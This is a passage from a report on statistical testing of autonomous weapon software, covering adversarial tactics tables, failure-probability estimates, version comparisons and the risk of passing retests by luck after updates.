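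| Version 2 fails less often than version 1 | Moderate | The opponents are a fair test of both versions | Compare again | The order may reverse |
| Failure probability for each tactic, with the worst marked | Moderate for each row, weak for the worst case | Correct disturbance model for each tactic, complete list of tactics | Estimate every row again | Add a row, which may be the new worst case |
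| One failure rate for combat | Weak | All of the above, plus a forecast of the opponent | Estimate again | Void |

### Showing that a failure exists

The convoy study supports the claim that a small, drifting GPS error can make this follower fail. One failing run proves this in the simulator, and repeating the failure on a real vehicle would remove most doubts about the simulator. Testers can make this claim without a disturbance model or a forecast of the opponent's behavior.

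If the simulation includes noise, testers should repeat the attack with fresh noise each time. An opponent can rely on an attack that works in 80 of 100 repetitions, but one that works only once may have depended on chance, such as a well-timed gust of wind.

The opposite claim, that no failure exists, is much harder to support. If a search finds no failures, testers can claim only that this method found none with this much computing. For example, the Go program KataGo's weakness to the ring attack went unnoticed for years.

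### Hazards that nobody chooses

Suppose an armed drone flies home after a training exercise and fails if it leaves its assigned area. Testers use wind measurements from the range and laboratory data on sensor noise to estimate a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, with a sampling error of 10%. Refitting the disturbance model to resampled data gives values between 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶. Over 50,000 flights, the main estimate implies a 10% chance of at least one failure, and the highest value implies 26%.

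The studies of aircraft collision avoidance support claims of this kind, though the same doubts about missed failure modes and assumed disturbances apply. Such claims suit training, transport and storage, where no enemy influences the conditions.

The same estimate can be badly wrong in combat. Suppose the drone leaves its area in 20% of flights in very strong winds, which occur on one flight in 100,000, and never otherwise. The average failure probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, as estimated. An opponent who attacks only in such winds forces the drone to fly in them, which raises the failure probability to 20%. Testers can guard against this misuse by reporting the failure probability for each range of wind speeds as well as the average.

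### Comparing two versions

Suppose testers run two versions of a weapon's software through the same 10,000 simulated engagements, 500 for each of 20 enemy tactics, with the same random disturbances, and get the following results:

| Result | Engagements |
|---|---|
| Both versions fail | 60 |
| Only version 1 fails | 60 |
| Only version 2 fails | 20 |
| Neither fails | 9,860 |

Version 1 fails 120 times and version 2 fails 80 times, a difference of 0.40 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is about 0.09 points, because the 60 shared failures cancel out. If each version were tested on separate random engagements, the standard error would be about 0.14 points, and testers would need roughly 2.5 times as many runs for the same precision.

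When two versions of a system are compared, errors in the disturbance model often affect both and partly cancel, but not always. In some of Stroeve's encounters, changing the pilot model reversed the ranking of TCAS and ACAS Xa.

The total can also hide a weakness against a particular tactic. Version 2 might fail in 20 of the 500 engagements with decoys and version 1 in 5. Version 2 would still be better overall, but it would fail four times as often as version 1 against an opponent who always used decoys. If version 2 fails no more often than version 1 against each tactic, it does at least as well against any fixed mixture of those tactics, so testers can rank the versions without knowing how often the opponent will use each one.

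The choice of opponents can favour one version. If engineers trained version 2 to resist the tactics in the test, it will look better than it is, as KataGo's defended versions did until they faced new adversaries. Training a new adversary against each version, with the same method and amount of computing, makes the comparison fairer.

### A table of tactics

A fictional air-defence weapon might have the following results.

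| Enemy tactic | Estimated failure probability | Share of past engagements |
|---|---|---|
| High, straight approach | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 90% |
| Low approach behind hills | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 9% |
| Decoys | 0.03 | 0.9% |
| Jamming | 0.01 | 0.09% |
| Decoys and jamming together | 0.20 (worst found) | 0.01% |

The middle column gives μ(a), the failure probability against each tactic a. With these values, testers can warn a commander which tactic makes failure most likely without assuming which one the opponent will choose.

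The tactics that matter most against an adaptive opponent take the fewest runs to estimate. For the worst tactic, 400 plain runs give a relative error of 10%. The high approach would take about 50 million plain runs to reach the same error, so it needs importance sampling, but an opponent who knows the weapon has little reason to choose that approach. Testers will have more trouble thinking of the dangerous tactics than estimating how often the weapon fails against them.

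The list is long because it has to include combinations of measures, and ten measures that an opponent can either use or not use give 1,024 combinations. In this example, decoys and jamming together cause far more failures than the 4% obtained by adding their separate probabilities, so testers cannot infer the last row from the two above it.

Testers also need wider limits if they want the limits for all the rows to hold at once. With 20 separate 95% limits, one will be wrong on average. Dividing the 5% allowance for error equally among the 20 rows raises the limit for N failure-free runs from about 3/N to 6/N. For 1,024 rows it is about 10/N. Each row then needs about three times as many runs as it would alone, so most of the extra runs come from the number of combinations rather than from the wider limits.

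The worst case in the table is only the worst one the testers have thought of. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Are You REDy?* says that military designers lack methods for simulating enemies who adapt, and that bias affects how they model enemy behaviour. This is a reason to have people outside the design team draw up the list, much as Stroeve wants authorities to use different models from those used by the designers of collision avoidance systems.

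The directive doesn't define "realistic and practicable countermeasures", but the phrase suggests that some rows matter more than others. Testers could add to each row what the tactic requires, such as a cheap transmitter, a hundred decoys or a stolen copy of the software. Commanders could then judge which tactics a particular opponent is able to use.

### One failure rate for combat

Multiplying the failure probability for each type of engagement by that type's share of past engagements and adding the results gives an overall failure probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, or about one failure in 3,000 engagements. About 80% of this comes from decoys. If the opponent switches to using decoys and jamming together, the failure probability rises to 0.20, about 600 times as high.

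Military planners need forecasts, for example to decide how many interceptors to buy, and past engagements may be the best evidence they have. Testers can defend the figure of one in 3,000 if they state that it assumes opponents will keep using the same tactics in the same proportions. If they omit that assumption, they present a forecast of the opponent's behaviour as a property of the weapon. Sixty combat engagements without a failure would put the failure probability below about 5%, but only for the tactics the enemy was using at the time.

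### When the software changes

Under the Department of Defense directive, changes made after initial operational testing require further tests to check that critical safety features still work. Each new operating state, such as a new mode, needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require another test of the whole system. The directive also requires evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. Quick updates can fix a weakness that an opponent has discovered, but failure probabilities estimated before an update apply only to the old version.

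Testers can save some of the work by rerunning the stored disturbances through the new software. The importance weights stay the same and only the outcomes change, provided the disturbance model does not depend on the weapon's state. If an update moved the failure threshold in the normal example from 4 to 5, testers could still estimate the new failure probability, 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, from the 450 disturbances drawn around 4, with a relative error of about 16%.

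This shortcut fails if the update creates a new failure mode that the stored disturbances don't reach, such as one below −3. Testers therefore need to search for failures again after an update, even if all the old cases pass.

Retesting a weapon after each update can also let it pass by luck. Suppose a weapon must complete 3,000 simulated engagements without a failure, which would normally show with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 10⁻³. A weapon whose true failure probability is exactly 10⁻³ has a 5% chance of passing. If engineers respond to each failed test with a change that makes no difference and then retest, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64%. Testers could keep that chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% among the 20 attempts, but each version would then need about 6,000 engagements without a failure.
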